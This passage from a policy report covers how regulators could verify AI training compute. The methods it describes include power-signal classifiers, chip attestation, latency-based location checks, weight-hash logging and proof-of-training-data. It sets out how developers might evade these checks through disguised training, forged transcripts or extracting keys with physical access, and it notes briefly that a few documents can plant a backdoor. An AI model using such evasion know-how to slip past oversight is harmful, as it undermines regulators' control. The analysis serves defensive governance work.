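| Rahman and Tajdari | 95.2% detected on average | 43% detected | Not measured |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | At least 99% detected for three of four | 48–88% detected | 28–69% of training speed, depending on disguise and model |
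| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | At least 95% of five-minute windows detected in 43 of 46 settings | 27% of windows detected, but 87% of runs within a day | 93% more computing for the same result |

The first two rows give results for disguises the classifier had not seen. Gargiulo and Kulp quote 98.2% as Rahman and Tajdari's average for such disguises, but Rahman and Tajdari report that figure for their whole collection. Their average for unseen disguises is 95.2%, or 92.2% including attacks by someone who knows how the classifier works.

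A developer who knows the detector can evade it much more easily. In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. In the last round, they assumed that the developer had obtained the classifier. Before retraining, it caught as little as 6% of the training. After retraining, it caught every disguise it had examples of. Whoever runs such a classifier would therefore have to keep it secret and update it often. The simulated building meter does better here because its results already assume an operator who knows the detector.

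Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of their hardest disguise to at least 98% by adding a rule that checks for the optimiser update. But they devised the rule after seeing where the classifier failed, so a new disguise might need another one. The rule also caused some extra false alarms on recordings they had not used to set it.

All these rates apply only to disguises that the researchers thought of. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a follow-up that uses the same kind of probe, tests a detector that learns only what the declared work looks like, without any examples of training, and checks whether new recordings match. In principle this could catch a disguise that nobody has anticipated. But the operator would have to declare its work precisely, since an honest change of model or software might look like a violation.

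The disguises in the table add substantial chip time. If the 93% overhead held for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, a developer that hid the run would need about 60 million chip-hours instead of 31 million, and would have to explain the extra hours to anyone auditing its use of chips. But the researchers measured that overhead on a model with 30 million weights, more than 10,000 times smaller. When they tuned the training settings to suit the disguise, the overhead fell to 81%. With the hardest disguise, 13% of the runs escaped detection for the whole simulated day, and nearly all of these would have escaped even with longer monitoring.

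Signals from several places could make training harder to hide. Rahman and Tajdari connected one desktop computer to a metered wall plug. During some disguised runs, the parts of the machine other than the GPU drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific jobs. The GPU's own counters did not show this difference. Reliable classification at each provider would also help catch runs that a developer splits among several providers, which a later section covers.

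### Why many alarms would be false

Even at 98% accuracy, how often an alarm is right depends on how common training is among the jobs a verifier checks.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flags 98.9% of training (its recall) and mistakenly flags 3.06% of other work (its false-positive rate). Suppose that these rates apply to whole jobs and that a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 5% are training.

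- Of the 500 training jobs, the classifier flags about 494.
- Of the 9,500 other jobs, it flags about 291.
- That makes 785 flagged jobs, of which about 63% are training.

More than a third of the customers suspected of training would not have done any. In the study, 97.4% of flags were correct, but more than half of the runs were training. If only 1% of a provider's jobs were training, about a quarter of the flags would be correct.

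The absence of a flag is much stronger evidence. Of the 9,215 jobs that the classifier does not flag in this example, only about six are training. A provider could use the classifier to set aside most jobs and examine the rest by other means, as long as few customers disguise their work.

If a method wrongly flags an unusual job once, it is likely to do so again, so a second check with the same method helps less than it would if the errors were independent. In that case, requiring two flags would raise the share of correct ones from 63% to about 98%. Kimpson and colleagues tested several detectors on five kinds of activity that are not training but have a similar rhythm, including a repetitive non-AI calculation, inference requests that arrive at regular intervals, and the cycling of a power controller. Every detector labelled each of them as training at least 97% of the time. Different evidence,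 such as the customer's job log or the number of chips used, would be more useful. For example, a flagged job that used eight chips for an hour cannot have been a frontier training run.

Continuous monitoring multiplies false alarms. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about three false alarms a day at an honest site. Kimpson and colleagues avoid this by adding up the evidence from successive windows and raising an alarm only when the total is strong enough. They had three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. Their calculation assumes that false alarms in different windows are unrelated, which may not be true of a real site where the same background equipment runs for weeks.

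### Reinforcement learning blurs the line

None of the four studies reports testing a reinforcement learning run, which combines inference with training. The model generates a large batch of attempts at its tasks, updates its weights, and then generates the next batch with the new weights.

In reinforcement learning, generating attempts often takes up most of each training step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and over 90%, and reports 49% and 58% in its own tests, which used shorter outputs. Generation uses the same software that serves customers.

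*Learning-Zone Energy* (2026) counts 4 FLOP per weight per token for generating and scoring an attempt and 6 for the update. By that count, ordinary training makes up 60% of the arithmetic in a run, even if the chips spend most of their hours on inference.

The length of the phases is a problem for all the detectors described above. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generating one batch typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for a leading reasoning model with 32 billion weights. A five-second recording, a 30-second stretch of counter readings and a five-minute window of meter readings could each fall entirely within the generation phase. A verifier would have to watch long enough to also see the updates.

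Even a perfect classifier can miss part of a training run if generating data and updating weights happen on different chips. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of a coding model with 12 billion weights, in which one set of GPUs generated attempts while another updated the weights. *ReFlow* (2026) describes the same division in other recent systems. A classifier watching the first set of chips would correctly label all their work as inference, even though that work produced data for training. The European Commission's general rule counts all computing that contributed to a model's capabilities, so it would seem to include this work.

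A better clue might be the movement of weights between the two sets. In the Mellum run, each attempt had to come from a version of the model at most two training steps behind the current one, so the generating chips repeatedly needed fresh weights. At 16 bits per weight, each full copy would be about 24 gigabytes. A service that answers customers has little reason to reload its model that often, so the transfers might stand out in records of network traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests watching for changes to the weights in a chip's memory, and estimates that this could be feasible within three years. Such a monitor should also flag the generating chips, because their weights change too.

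The distinction between training and other work may matter less in future, even if verifiers learn to draw it reliably. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that it may stop being a dependable boundary for regulation, partly because developers can now make a finished model more capable by giving it more compute during inference. A rule that restricts only training would miss that gain.

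## What a chip can prove about itself

A chip's power and memory readings reach a verifier through software on the operator's servers, where a dishonest operator could change them. A signature made inside the chip is much harder to fake. Recent NVIDIA accelerators each contain a secret key that their owners should be unable to read. The chip can use this key to sign a short report on its identity, firmware and settings. This process, called attestation, does not cover the work the chip has been doing, so a verifier still needs bills, logs and meters.

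### The attestation procedure

NVIDIA runs an online service that checks these reports. Intel (2026) offers a similar service, Trust Authority, which checks Intel processors itself and forwards reports from NVIDIA chips to NVIDIA. The procedure has five steps:

1. The manufacturer fixes a different secret key in each chip. A certificate that traces back to NVIDIA vouches for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
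2. The chip measures its own state. It computes hashes of its firmware and notes settings such as whether debugging is switched off.
3. The party doing the checking sends a challenge, a long random number that nobody has used before.
4. The chip signs a report containing the measurements and the random number. Because the number is new, the operator cannot submit an old report from before it changed the firmware.
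5. NVIDIA's service compares the measurements with reference values, which NVIDIA produces whenever it builds a new version of the firmware. It also checks that the certificate is still valid, and then returns a pass or a fail.

Intel's documentation includes a sample result for two chips from Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper. For each chip, the result lists the model, a unique identifier, the firmware and driver versions, and the outcome of every check, including whether NVIDIA has revoked the certificate. A single true-or-false value covers both chips. NVIDIA signs its verdict, so an operator can forward it to a verifier but cannot alter it without invalidating the signature.

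The random number protects a verifier only if the verifier, or someone it trusts, chose it. When a customer asks Intel's service to check only the GPU, Intel's software on the customer's side generates the number. That is fine for a company checking its own rented machines, but an outsider checking someone else's machines would want to send its own number.

All of this depends on NVIDIA. Intel's service and NVIDIA's check different parts of the machine, so although Intel describes them as two independent verifiers, Intel's does not provide a second opinion on the GPU. A customer can run the GPU check with locally installed software, but that software still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. An American regulator may be comfortable with this arrangement, but a foreign government would have to accept an American company's judgement of which firmware is sound. Also,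 if NVIDIA's service is down, Intel's issues no result at all, so a missing report can have an innocent cause.

### What a pass proves

A pass means that a genuine chip was switched on, had its own key, and was running firmware that NVIDIA recognises. This helps with an inventory, because non-working replicas like those in the smuggling case described earlier cannot answer a challenge, whatever serial numbers they carry. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest that inspectors check serial numbers first and then confirm them by attestation of a powered-on chip. They note that attestation takes more time and money than reading labels.

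Passing attestation does not show which job the chip ran or for how long. Intel's sample result has no field for a job, a customer or a number of hours. If a chip passes at noon two days in a row, it may have spent the time in between training a model, answering questions from the public or doing nothing, and the reports would look the same in each case. Attestation therefore helps establish which chips were present, but helps very little in estimating training compute.

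### Confidential computing and the size of a cluster

Attestation is somewhat more closely tied to the job itself when a customer uses confidential computing to hide its work from the host. According to Intel, a GPU cannot provide this protection alone. The server's main processor (CPU) first sets up a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host cannot read. The virtual machine and the GPU then exchange keys and encrypt the data passing between them. Intel therefore recommends attesting the CPU and GPU together.

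The CPU's part of the report includes a hash of the software the virtual machine started with. If a verifier already knows the hash of an approved program, such as one that can only run inference, a match is evidence of what kind of work the machine is doing. The hash does not identify the data or weights the program loaded afterwards. For that, a verifier would need logs of the model's weights, which the next section covers.

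These tools are documented to cover far fewer chips than a large training run uses. As of June 2026, Intel's service can attest up to eight GPUs per request, the usual number in one server, on both the H100 and the newer B200. It returns a result for each chip and one for the group. These results establish that eight genuine chips are in a known state, but not that a single protected job is using all of them.

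At a conference in June 2026, two NVIDIA engineers presented a confidential-computing system that spans several servers, as well as attestation for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs that work as one machine (Nertney and Gilson, 2026). According to the talk's abstract, it is still difficult to bind the separate GPUs, processors and network switches together so that nobody can substitute a part or pass off one machine's answers as another's.

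Even a working 72-GPU system would cover only a fraction of a frontier run. To attest the 16,384 GPUs that Meta used for Llama 3, a verifier would have to send at least 2,048 requests through Intel's service or attest 228 racks of the newer type. Even if all 2,048 requests passed, they would not prove that the GPUs were all working on the same model. Network records or the scheduler's log would have to show that.

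### Counting operations inside the chip

A chip that kept a signed count of its own FLOP would be much more useful, because the verifier could read the total instead of multiplying chip-hours by a guessed utilisation. The verifier would still have to subtract inference and repeated work, since the chip would count those too.

H100s already have counters for FLOP, memory accesses, power and data traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, describes adapting them as the cheapest way to build a meter, but the weakest against a dishonest operator. Engineers designed the counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware. The review suggests using them in the near term for domestic regulation, where providers cooperate.

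*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also describes two designs that would need new hardware. One adds a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure to monitor all instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip. Engineers would have only one part to protect, but it would be a single point of failure, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down. The other design spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. At up to 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. They would be hard to disable all at once, but no enclosure would protect them. They could also stop a chip whose allowance had run out, which raises fears of remote shutdown, discussed in a later section.

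Neither design has a working prototype. Ansari cites one estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the new chips, and that it would take another four years before enough of them were in use. On that schedule, widespread on-chip metering would take at least five and a half years, and perhaps eight.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, is a current example of attestation added to ordinary record-keeping. Its agent, a small program on each GPU server, reads data from the server, its GPUs, the network and the links between GPUs, and streams it to NVIDIA's cloud. The agent cannot change the server's configuration. Besides the readings listed in the first section, the service reports failing memory, faulty connections, downtime and differences in drivers or firmware across the fleet. Owners can group machines by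 site, set an alert for low utilisation and download past readings.

The service also runs the attestation procedure on each supported GPU once a day, or whenever the customer asks, and shows the result next to that GPU in the customer's inventory. A year of these results would be a fairly detailed record of which chips a company had and when each was in a known state.

The utilisation history would be more useful to a verifier estimating training compute. But NVIDIA describes the chip as signing only the integrity measurements, so a dishonest operator might be able to alter the utilisation and power readings while the daily integrity checks continued to pass.

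NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but it attests only the two newer generations. The limit seems to lie in the service rather than the hardware, since Intel's service attests the H100, a Hopper GPU. Until NVIDIA adds attestation for Hopper, a cloud company can use Fleet Intelligence to list its H100s and record their temperatures, but not to prove cryptographically that they are genuine.

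NVIDIA first offered the service as an option, then made it a requirement for some cloud companies. In December 2025, when the company was still demonstrating the software privately, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it as an optional update that could also estimate a chip's location. NVIDIA made the software generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It then began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relays a Bloomberg report, adds that NVIDIA does not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

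On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States. NVIDIA says this will let these companies verify the identity and location of their chips during audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that enforces export controls. NVIDIA will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the products are still there.

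The requirement's effect is hard to judge because NVIDIA has not announced when it starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At the time of the announcement, the service covered just over 100,000 GPUs, about as many as the single Meta cluster described in the first section. The requirement also leaves out American clouds and developers that own their data centres, the companies behind many of the largest training runs. If a neocloud does enrol, however, switching off the agent would now leave a visible gap that the company would have to explain.

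### Locating a chip from network delay

An inventory is of limited use if the chips are not in their recorded locations. NVIDIA's announcement does not specify how Fleet Intelligence will determine the chips' locations for an audit. The NVIDIA official TRT World quoted in 2025 described measuring the communication delay between a chip and servers that NVIDIA runs.

This method combines attestation with a stopwatch. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed answer. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

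d ≤ v × t / 2

Here d is the distance, t is the round-trip time, and v is the signal's highest possible speed. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond.

In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets the chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending it a request. If the signal went through fibre, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, which nothing can exceed, the limit is 1,500 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip cannot be there.

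A slow answer proves much less. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls round-trip time one-sided evidence, because an operator can add delay but cannot make a signal arrive sooner than physics allows. If the answer in Kuala Lumpur took 40 milliseconds, the chip might be in China, or it might be nearby on a congested network. The verifier therefore has to ask for a fast answer from a place where the chip is allowed to be, and treat the lack of one as a reason to investigate further.

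A verifier can narrow the area down by using several landmarks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains the simplest way, which is to draw a circle around each landmark at the chip's maximum possible distance and find the region where all the circles overlap. The circles tend to be too large because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays. A verifier can shrink them by assuming a typical internet speed instead of the physical maximum, but then a chip on an unusually fast connection will appear closer than it is. Avellar and Grunewald warn about this and about landmarks that an adversary has taken over. They recommend a dense network of landmarks near countries with a high risk of smuggling, and a central register of where each chip should be.

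Precision depends mostly on how close the nearest landmarks are. In tests for *Unprivileged Topology Certificates*, the method located a B200 to within 79 kilometres in a region with many landmarks, but an older V100 with no trustworthy landmark nearby only to within 298 kilometres. The best reported figure is about 20 miles (32 kilometres), which Voltgrid News, citing another outlet, attributes to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Light in fibre travels 32 kilometres and back in about a third of a millisecond, so small delays in a server or switch matter. This precision is usually enough to identify the country but not to tell two neighbouring data centres apart, and sites close to a border may need greater precision.

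The method is cheap by industry standards. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Developers have built a basic prototype for the H100. The method's main weakness is that it can't check chips between the factory and installation, because a chip can't answer a challenge until it is installed. If smugglers diverted a shipment during that period, the verifier would need delivery records to know that chips were missing.

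A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. A company in one country can rent chips in another and train a model on them without importing any hardware, and the landmarks would show every chip in its permitted place. To find out who rented the chips, a verifier has to check the compute provider's contracts and bills.

### When the operator has the chip in its hands

Attestation can be trusted only if its keys stay secret. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that used physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from recent Intel and AMD server processors. The team did not extract keys from any GPU, but showed that stealing the CPU keys also undermined confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs, which relies on the CPU. Intel and AMD replied that these protections are not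 designed to withstand physical attacks.

That answer is reasonable for a customer who rents machines from an honest cloud company with locked doors and guards. It doesn't help a verifier who suspects the operator, because the operator controls both. The attack takes skill, but anyone who can buy thousands of accelerators can afford the $1,000 of equipment.

How much a pass proves therefore depends on who might be lying. A tenant normally has no physical access to the hardware, so a compute provider's attestation records remain good evidence against a dishonest one. When the operator is the suspect, a pass from a machine that nobody else has inspected is closer to the operator's own statement. Attestation still makes cheating harder, particularly on a large scale. Each chip has its own key and identifier, so one stolen GPU key could impersonate only one chip, and a verifier with a register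 of identifiers could notice the same one appearing in two places. NVIDIA can also revoke a certificate once it learns a key has leaked.

Ansari argues that no chip will resist a determined state forever, and that hardware for this purpose should be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitor nuclear sites with equipment that shows if someone has tampered with it. For AI chips, this would mean seals and regular visits in addition to signatures, so that an operator who opened a server to extract its keys would risk being caught.

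Another approach avoids stored keys. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access could extract the keys in GPUs too. They propose identifying a GPU by its fingerprint, a pattern of small physical differences between chips. Their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* also combines a fingerprint with network delay, so it can check rented GPUs that offer no attestation. Its guarantees are weaker than those of a sound key, and it needs some cooperation from the host, who can always cut the power or refuse to run the test.

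A verifier can also ask to inspect the chip itself. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Removing the selected chips should not disrupt a data centre much. Staff at one American supercomputing centre already replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 GPUs each year because of faults. Embassy staff would need secure storage and enough training to recognise a replica or a swapped serial number.

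## Tying a log to a particular training run

Attestation does not show which models a chip has helped to train. A job log may name the model, but a developer hiding a run can enter a false name. A better record would be something only a particular run could have produced. The model's weights are a natural choice, because they change at every step and the chips have to hold them in memory during training.

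### Logging the weights

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a scheme around this idea. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) It works as follows:

1. At random moments, the firmware on each chip pauses the work and copies the weights in the chip's memory. A large model does not fit on one chip, so the copy is usually only a piece of it.
2. The firmware computes a hash of the copy. It stores the hash in memory that no other software can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. The copy itself stays with the operator.
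3. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, which consists of the settings, the training data in the order the model processed them, and the checkpoints.
4. An inspector picks some of the operator's chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer produces the matching piece of the weights and the transcript of the run it came from. The verifier re-runs short stretches of the run to check that the transcript is genuine, and then checks whether the run broke any rule.

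The copies have to be taken at random times because a developer that knew when the next one was due could load a harmless model just beforehand. The developer then has to hand over the original weights, since no others would match the stored hash. A piece of a large model contains millions or billions of numbers, so two different runs will almost never produce the same piece. To disguise a forbidden run, the developer would need a false transcript that plausibly leads to those particular numbers.

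Re-running requires the developer's data and weights, which companies guard closely. Shavit suggests using a small "trusted cluster" that both sides have checked and that has no outside connection. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript. The developer later loads the real files onto the cluster, where the verifier's software confirms that they match the hashes, runs the tests and reports only the results.

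Shavit presents this as a high-level design with unsolved problems. The firmware has to know which part of the memory holds the weights, but different programs put them in different places. The firmware also cannot easily recognise work unrelated to AI, such as climate models, that runs on the same chips. Until it can, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging, so the guarantee would cover only the chips that an owner agrees to have monitored. The developer would also have to keep transcripts of small runs, because a single piece of the weights does not reveal how large its run was. One checkpoint can take up terabytes.

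### How many chips to inspect

An inspector does not need to see every chip, because one incriminating hash is enough. If an undeclared run uses a share *p* of the chips and the inspector picks *s* of them at random, the probability of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>s</sup>

If a run uses a fraction p of the chips, each random pick misses it with probability 1 − p, and the run goes undetected only if every pick misses. If the run uses 1% of the chips and the inspector samples 300, all 300 miss with probability 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so the inspector finds at least one of the run's chips with about 95% probability. That probability is about the same for a fleet of 30,000 chips or 3 million, as long as the run uses 1% of it. If the run uses only 0.1%, the inspector needs about 3,000 picks to reach 95%.

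A sampled chip is useful only if it logged a hash during the run. In Shavit's examples, each chip logs one every ten days on average, so a chip that spent 30 days on the run has a 95% chance of having logged at least one. This lowers the probability of success in the example only slightly, to 94%.

Shavit calculated how many inspections a verifier would need to catch a large run within a month of its end with 90% probability:

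| Limit on training compute | Inspections a year, 100,000 H100s | Inspections a year, 10 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

These figures assume that a run reaches at least twice the limit, because weights from before the limit are not evidence of a violation. They also assume that the chips always work at their peak rate. A real run needs more chips or more time, which makes it easier to find.

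If algorithmic efficiency keeps improving about sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a verifier who wants to catch models of the same capability will have to keep lowering the compute limit, and will need about six times as many inspections each year as the year before. For 10 million H100s and a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today, the number would rise from about 7,600 inspections this year to 46,000 the next.

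Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer raises a developer's chance of escaping detection by less than 5%, because inspectors return every month. Several companies that each lend a few chips to a shared run are a bigger problem, since a verifier would have to sample all their chips as one pool. If the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that catching runs of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP anywhere would take about 232,000 inspections a year and 232 inspectors. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

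### Checking the transcript

The inspections catch a violation only if the verifier can recognise a false transcript. Shavit's method for this comes from proof of learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues devised partly to settle disputes over who had trained a model (*Proof-of-Learning*, 2021). The developer saves checkpoints during training and records which data it used between them. The verifier then chooses some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, it trains from the earlier checkpoint on the recorded data and checks that the result is close to the later one.

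Jia and colleagues argued that a thief who had only the finished weights would need at least as much computing as the original training to work backwards to a plausible history. Other researchers then found ways to forge a proof with less computing. A forger can start from weights that look random but are already close to the finished model. They can also alter or reorder the training examples so that each step moves the weights in the desired direction. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey, reports that Fang and colleagues found systemic weaknesses in proof of learning, and that fixing them depends on a better understanding of how training works.

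Detecting a forged training transcript is harder for a regulator than it is in a dispute over who owns a model. Someone who stole a model has no reason to spend more on a forgery than it would cost to train a new model, but a developer hiding a forbidden run might. The developer can also base the forgery on the real transcript.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) addressed this harder case in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Their "proof of training data" requires the developer to convince the verifier that a particular dataset produced the model. They added two defences to the earlier method.

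One method fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer hashes the whole dataset together with a short random number and uses the result as the seed for both. Changing a single character in one document completely changes the starting weights and the order. A forger cannot craft examples to steer the weights, because it must choose the data before it knows the starting weights.

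The other defence uses the fact that a model is slightly better at predicting text it has just trained on than similar text it has never seen, and that this advantage fades. The verifier tests each checkpoint on a sample of the data that the developer says came just before it. An invented checkpoint will not show the advantage. If a developer splices two runs together, the model will not show it on the data from before the splice.

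With a 1% sample of the data, these tests used 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any re-running. Choi and colleagues tried them on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and on published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion. The memory effect was clearer in the larger models. The tests detected spliced runs and checkpoints the researchers had made by averaging two real ones.

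Extra data is harder to detect, because the verifier cannot test a model on documents it does not know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one segment of a run, the memory test showed nothing unusual, but the weights had moved suspiciously far in that segment, and re-running it gave a different result. They concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would still go undetected. This gap is tolerable when enforcing a limit on training compute, since a little extra data takes little extra computing. It is a serious flaw when enforcing a rule about what the data may contain, because a few documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

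The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, because the developer cannot hash examples that the model has not yet generated. Reinforcement learning now accounts for much of the work on leading models, so a proof of training data could leave a large part of a modern run unchecked.

### Why honest re-runs disagree

Two honest runs of the same code on the same data usually end with slightly different weights, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives the same result. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

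GPUs keep more digits but have the same problem. They add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the model of chip, the software and the number of chips sharing the work. The order can change the last digit of the result, and that difference affects every later step. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes other causes. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, and others round twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Different makes of chip also produce different random numbers from the same seed.

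Using shorter numbers makes training cheaper, but it also makes a model's output more sensitive to how the model is split across GPUs. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) split a model across four GPUs instead of two and found that 18 times as many of its predicted tokens changed with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers.

A verifier who re-runs a segment therefore has to accept a near match, and a developer can hide small changes within that margin. If runs repeated exactly, any difference would show that the transcript was wrong. An exact re-run would also reproduce the hashes in the chips' logs, so the verifier could compare the hashes directly.

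### Making a run repeat exactly

The fix with the lowest overhead is to make the chips add in the same order every time. Rhyner and colleagues list a 2% overhead for a version of NVIDIA's training software, Megatron Core, that does this. Large developers have their own reasons to want repeatable runs, such as finding bugs. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that the training system for DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, is repeatable from end to end.

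Two training runs with Megatron Core give matching results only if they use the same kind of GPU and divide the work between chips in the same way. To repeat even one step of Llama 3's training this way, a verifier would need the same arrangement of 16,384 GPUs. A verifier with a small trusted cluster needs results that match across different hardware and different numbers of chips.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) achieved exact matches across three types of NVIDIA GPU. In their method, the developer calculates with more digits than it needs, rounds the results and records which way it rounded the borderline ones, so that the verifier can round them the same way. The researchers tested it on models with at most 117 million weights.

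*OPEN-1B* goes much further and describes a whole language model that Gensyn trained so that others could repeat the run. The model has 1.6 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s for about a month. Gensyn fixed the order of the data and of every addition, and published a hash for each of the 80,957 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on a single machine, even an Apple computer or one without a GPU, and compare the result with the published hash.

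Exact repetition made training much slower. On the same hardware, Gensyn's software ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than standard training software. Computing the hashes added about six seconds to every step, but Gensyn expects to eliminate nearly all of that delay by moving the work onto the GPUs.

*CertiSum* (November 2026) takes much less computation. It relies on an exact sum being the same whatever order the numbers are added in. Numbers with only 4 bits are so coarse that the chip's 32-bit total can usually hold their exact sum without rounding. In a test with an 8-billion-weight model, at least 99.2% of matrix multiplication results were exact. The software checks whether each result is certain to be exact and, if not, recomputes it more carefully.

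Rhyner and colleagues trained that model for 200 steps separately on AMD and NVIDIA chips, and all the weights matched bit for bit. On models with 8 to 14 billion weights, the method made each step 12% to 61% slower than ordinary 4-bit training, or up to 77% slower with small inputs. It was still up to 1.24 times as fast as ordinary 16-bit training, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers could make its training exactly repeatable and save time.

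| Method | Where results match exactly | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | Same NVIDIA GPUs, same division of work | 2% more time |
| *CertiSum* | NVIDIA and AMD chips, different divisions of work | 12–77% more time than ordinary 4-bit training |
| *OPEN-1B* | NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors, Apple chips | 5.2–6.8 times the normal time |

*CertiSum* currently looks like the best option for large models, but 200 steps is a short test, and frontier models have far more than 14 billion weights.

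The verifier may also be able to imitate the chip, leaving the developer's software unchanged. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, worked out how several generations of NVIDIA GPUs round numbers and the order in which they add them. Their software reproduces the GPUs' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, with no burden on the developer. A complete re-run would also have to reproduce the rest of the training step, including how the chips combine their results.

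Even when training steps can be repeated exactly, a verifier must still choose which ones to check, and small changes are hard to find. Suppose a developer had tampered with 10 of Open-1B's 80,957 steps. By the sampling formula, a verifier who repeated 300 random steps would have less than a 4% chance of finding at least one of them. For a 95% chance, they would have to repeat more than 20,000 steps, over a quarter of the run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many independent auditors to check a few steps each until they have covered the whole run. That is possible because Gensyn published all its data and code, which a commercial developer would not do.

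### Certificates, receipts and network recorders

These re-running methods all exist as working software. A match proves that the declared recipe leads to the declared weights, but it doesn't show which chips did the work. Several proposals would use hardware to show this, but they are much less advanced.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests workload certificates, signed statements from a chip about the job it ran. Unlike attestation, a certificate would have to identify the code, the model and the data. Trusted system software on the chip could in principle do this, because it has access to both the programs and the memory. But a developer can write code that disguises what it does or where it keeps the weights. The paper listed this as an unsolved problem in 2025 and warned that chips without strong enough security might need replacing.

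In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose that the guarantee processor described earlier, a separate chip, sign a receipt for the accelerator's work. The processors could combine their receipts into a single claim, for example that training a model took fewer than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact total. If someone tried to open the sealed enclosure around the two chips, the device would erase its signing key.

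The enclosure is meant to resist even a government with physical access. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design open so that rival states can inspect it. They're confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. Ansari's 2026 review found no working prototype.

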